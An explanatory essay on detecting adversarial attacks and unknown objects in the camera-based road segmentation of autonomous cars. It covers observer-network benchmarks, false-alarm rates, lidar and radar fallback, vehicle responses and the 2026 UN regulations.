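Averaging separately for each predicted class was among the best methods in Guarino and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images, but it is riskier against an attacker, because the attacker controls the label map that defines the classes.

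No single method was best in every case, so Guarino and colleagues combined several. They describe each uncertainty map by a list of numbers, including measures of how clustered the uncertainty is and how much of it lies along edges, then fit a probability distribution to the lists from ordinary images. A map with an improbable list gets a high score. This approach needs no attacked images, and it could in principle detect a map with unusually little uncertainty, which a many-step attack can produce. They did not test it on attacks, and it failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images on one collection of tissue samples.

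### Averaging over objects

The instance-aware observer of 2022 averages the scores inside each object's outline. Its FPR95 on CamVid OOD was 31.3 with outlines from a network trained on street scenes and 8.7 with outlines from one trained on everyday photographs. It fell to 1.0 when Besnier and colleagues used outlines from the human labels, so nearly all the remaining error came from the outlines rather than the observer's scores.

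The same paper also scores whole objects instead of pixels, with less favorable results. The table gives the AUROC for telling unknown objects from known ones, excluding small objects.

| Collection | Source of the outlines | MC dropout | ObsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | network trained on street scenes | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| CamVid OOD | network trained on everyday photographs | 84.6 | 89.6 |
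| CamVid OOD | human labels | 85.5 | 94.3 |
| BDD Anomaly | network trained on street scenes | 52.6 | 55.8 |
| BDD Anomaly | network trained on everyday photographs | 62.2 | 64.5 |
| BDD Anomaly | human labels | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| StreetHazards | network trained on street scenes | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| StreetHazards | network trained on everyday photographs | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| StreetHazards | human labels | 86.0 | 87.5 |

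Without human outlines, both methods were close to chance on StreetHazards and not far above it on BDD Anomaly. In five of the six rows with automatic outlines, the outlining network found too few unknown objects for Besnier and colleagues to compute an FPR95. The 8.7 comes from the sixth row, where the network trained on everyday photographs was run on CamVid OOD.

The pixel-level result of 31.3 is hard to reconcile with this. If the filter had deleted the scores on more than 5% of the animals' pixels, no useful threshold could have flagged 95% of those pixels. Perhaps the outlines covered most of each animal but were too loose to count as matches, which required an overlap of more than half.

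The filter can also delete the scores that reveal an attack on plain road. Besnier and colleagues include confusion between road and pavement among the background errors it removes, but an attacker might want to cause that confusion. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for two EU bodies, Dede, Hamon and colleagues describe paint on the road that misguides navigation as a typical attack. A sensible design would use both rules: the object average for strange things on the road and the sliding window for everything else.

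### The road-anomaly benchmark

The public benchmark results give some idea of how many false regions a threshold lets through. Besnier and colleagues report an average precision of 75.4% for ObsNet and 28.9% for MC dropout, but don't name the benchmark track. The MC dropout figures match those that Chan, Lis and colleagues report in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* for RoadAnomaly21, a set of 100 web photographs that contain no attacks. Each photograph shows at least one object, such as an animal or an odd vehicle, that doesn't fit any Cityscapes class.

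Average precision depends on how common the positives are. Unknown objects fill about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21, so random scoring would get about 14%. MC dropout gets twice that, and ObsNet gets five times that. The benchmark's other track, RoadObstacle21, scores only the road surface ahead. Random scoring would get about 0.3% there, while MC dropout got 3.7% and the plain softmax probability got 15.7%.

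To count objects rather than pixels, Chan and colleagues turned each score map into marked regions. They chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the labelled test images, which a vehicle could not do, and discarded regions smaller than 500 pixels. By their most lenient criterion, MC dropout found only 87 of the 262 objects and marked 1,320 false regions, or 13 per photograph. The best method in their comparison, which was trained on images of unknown objects, found 177 and marked 413 false regions.

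ObsNet has a separate entry in the benchmark, and Besnier and colleagues don't give its counts. On average, 53% of the area of a region ObsNet marked lay on an unknown object, compared with 17% for MC dropout. That would make ObsNet a much better alarm, though the benchmark lets entrants clean up their own regions, which may account for some of the lead.

In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues attribute the scattered false regions to classifying each pixel separately, and propose judging whole segments of the image instead. They also say the threshold is hard to choose.

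Every photograph in RoadAnomaly21 contains something unusual, so the benchmark can't measure how often a detector would sound an alarm on an ordinary drive.

### How often the alarm would go off

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary frames, which would be an excellent result in most of the studies above, it will raise 36 false alarms an hour.

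The usual remedy is to raise the alarm only after several frames in a row are flagged. This would solve the problem if errors in successive frames were independent. Two given frames would both be flagged falsely one time in a million, which would mean one false alarm in about 28 hours. Requiring three frames would reduce that to one in about 28,000 hours.

But errors in consecutive frames are not independent, because a hedge that the observer misclassifies in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later and looks much the same. Chan and colleagues similarly note that test sets built from densely sampled video contain many images but little variety.

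Suppose that a false alarm in one frame is followed by another in the next with probability $r$. With 36 false frames an hour, the number of separate runs that last at least $k$ frames is then

$$36\,(1-r)\,r^{\,k-1}$$

The table counts each run as one alarm.

| Frames in a row required | Alarms an hour, independent frames | Alarms an hour, $r = 0.5$ | Alarms an hour, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
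| 1 | 36 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

When $r$ is 0.9, false frames come in runs that last a second on average, so there are fewer separate alarms. Requiring three frames then removes only a fifth of those alarms, whereas it would reduce them by a factor of a million if frames were independent. The value of $r$ matters more than almost anything else in this calculation, and it can't be measured from single-image collections such as CamVid OOD.

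Waiting for several suspicious frames also delays the alarm and can cause missed detections. Waiting for ten frames puts the alarm 0.9 seconds after the first suspicious frame, and a car at 50 km/h covers 12.5 metres in that time. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of flagging each attacked frame, it flags all three frames in a given run of three only 51% of the time. Requiring three flagged frames out of five raises this to 94% and would still remove nearly all isolated false alarms.

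An attacker could avoid triggering such a rule by altering only every third frame. This would probably achieve little, because the planner would still receive the correct labels for the two frames in between.

Attacks are also much rarer than hedges. If a car met one attack in 10,000 hours of driving (an invented figure, but a worrying rate if true) and had 2.9 false alarms an hour, it would give about 29,000 false alarms for every attack, and the driver would switch the system off within a day.

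The published tests are far too small to rule this out. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on CamVid's 233 test images could still raise them on up to 1.3% of frames, at 95% confidence, or about 460 an hour. To show that false alarms happen less than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need roughly 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without one. The industry has such recordings, and they need no pixel labels, because any alarm on a drive without an attack or a hazard is false.

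### What set it off

An alarm that remains after all this still doesn't show what caused it, but other evidence could help identify the cause. The clues in this table follow from the geometry of the scene and are plausible but untested.

| Cause | Second camera on the same car | As the car approaches | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered data from one camera | normal picture | pattern need not follow anything in the scene | unaffected |
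| Printed patch or painted marking | shows it too | stays on its surface and grows | flat surface |
| Unknown object | shows it too | grows | solid shape |
| Glare or a dirty lens | often different | follows the sun or stays fixed in the image | mostly unaffected |

Over the next two seconds of driving, a planner that can't trust its labels for the road ahead should slow down, whether the cause is an unknown object, such as a sheep, or an attack. The cause matters afterwards, because the manufacturer would add training images to handle an unknown object, but would respond to an intrusion into the camera's data link with a security patch and perhaps a call to the police.

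Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, doubts that attackers will alter the data from a vehicle's camera, because anyone with that much access could do something cruder and more effective, such as filling the frame with invalid values. He regards small digital perturbations mainly as a way to study worst-case noise, and physical objects as the realistic threat, since they never pass through intrusion-detection software. If he is right, the attack in the ObsNet supplement is closer to a stress test than to a realistic attack. His argument has a weakness, though, because invalid values are easy to notice, whereas a frame missing only its pedestrians would pass every simple check.

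### Whether lidar or radar can take over

In arguing for detecting attacks instead of withstanding them, Besnier and colleagues assume that other sensors can take over from the camera. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its outline is much coarser, but it measures speed directly and works in fog. How well lidar and radar can replace the camera depends on the task.

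| What the camera's labels tell the planner | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Something solid is ahead | good | good for vehicles, weaker for people and stationary objects |
| It is moving | by comparing scans | good |
| It is a person, not a post | partly, from its shape | poor |
| Where the lane runs | partly, from reflective paint or a stored map | no |
| The colour of a traffic light, the text of a sign | no | no |

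The premise is sound for an attack that deletes pedestrians from the label map. An independent lidar still detects a person-sized object in the road, and the car can stop for it without identifying it. Lidar can also show that the road is flat where a poster makes the camera report an obstacle. It helps little against false lane markings or an altered sign, because these attacks don't change the shape of the road or the sign.

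The premise also requires the fallback to work without the camera. Many perception systems feed camera and lidar data into a single network, and some published attacks mislead such networks by altering only what the camera sees. Others use one physical object shaped so that both sensors miss it. Combining sensors generally makes attacks harder but not impossible. A separate, simpler lidar program that only looks for solid obstacles may be a better fallback than an improved combined network, because an attack on the camera can't affect it.

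Radar and lidar also fail, and if the camera alarm goes off in heavy rain, the lidar may be degraded too.

### What the car should do

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested whether a driving program can use a warning. In a simulator, the program had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible, behind two cars that kept braking, and could accelerate and brake but not steer. It saw the road as a small overhead label map, from which the experimenters sometimes deleted cars, much as an attacker might.

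They trained three versions by trial and error:

- The first trained only on correct maps. When a car in front was missing from the map, it always crashed into it.
- The second trained on faulty maps without any warning. It became cautious all the time, braked more and kept a larger distance. Even with a correct map, it finished only about 70% of its runs.
- The third trained on faulty maps and received a signal that identified which cars were missing. It braked less than the second and followed more closely when the map was correct, then dropped back when it was not.

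The warning let the program drive cautiously only when needed. It did not make the program safe, since the third version finished only 33% of its test runs with changing faults and reacted to changes with some delay. The signal was also never wrong or late, and it identified the missing car, whereas an observer would only mark the patch of road where the labels look doubtful. A signal with 2.9 false alarms an hour might well push the program back towards the constant caution of the second version, but Grabowsky and colleagues didn't test one.

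A designer can choose from several responses, and the harsher ones need a much lower rate of false alarms.

| Response | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Record the frames and carry on | helps the manufacturer find the cause | no protection at the time |
| Treat the flagged area as unknown and rely on lidar there | local, and hardly noticeable if the alarm is false | fails for lanes, lights and signs |
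| Slow down and leave more room | gives every other system more time | obstructs traffic if it happens often |
| Hand over to a human driver | a person is not misled by most of these attacks | takes seconds, and a driverless car has nobody to ask |
| Pull over and stop | ends the exposure | needs the perception that has just failed |
| Brake hard in the lane | fastest protection from a hidden obstacle | a car behind may run into it |

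Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the energy a car would carry into a collision by 64%, and a false alarm delays its passengers by only a few seconds. Hard braking makes sense only if a second source, such as the lidar, confirms an obstacle, or if the flagged area lies directly in the car's path and no other source can show that it is empty.

An attacker who only wants the car to stop can exploit the harsher responses. A poster that confuses the target network is enough if the observer detects the confusion. A better detector makes this attack more reliable, which is an argument for mild responses by default.

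### What the rules ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the new UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to argue in a safety case that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The draft rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

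A manufacturer that uses an observer would therefore have to defend its own figures for missed attacks and false alarms, and keep checking them on the road. The arithmetic above and the choice of response would both belong in its safety case. A June proposal for a parallel set of global technical rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how a driving system reacts to failures, whether by entering a fallback mode, relying on redundancy, running different kinds of systems side by side or switching functions off.

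A vehicle whose target network has no label for animals would need another way to detect them, such as an observer network. During the May consultations, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among the "other road users", and the meeting postponed the question to July. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

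Deliberate attacks fall mainly under UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, take measures to detect and prevent attacks, and keep data for analysing attacks afterwards. The EU's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must guard against, but it leaves most requirements for cars to the separate law on vehicle approval.

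Dede and colleagues' recommendations are not binding, but they address the engineering more directly. They ask manufacturers to assess the security of AI components repeatedly throughout their life, because both the models and the attacks change, and to prepare plans for handling incidents. They also warn against adding security controls at the end of development, and an observer trained beside a finished network largely fits that description. To meet the recommendations, a manufacturer would have to retrain and retest the observer with every update of the target network, against attacks newer than the ones it learned from, and decide before the first alarm who will review the recorded frames.
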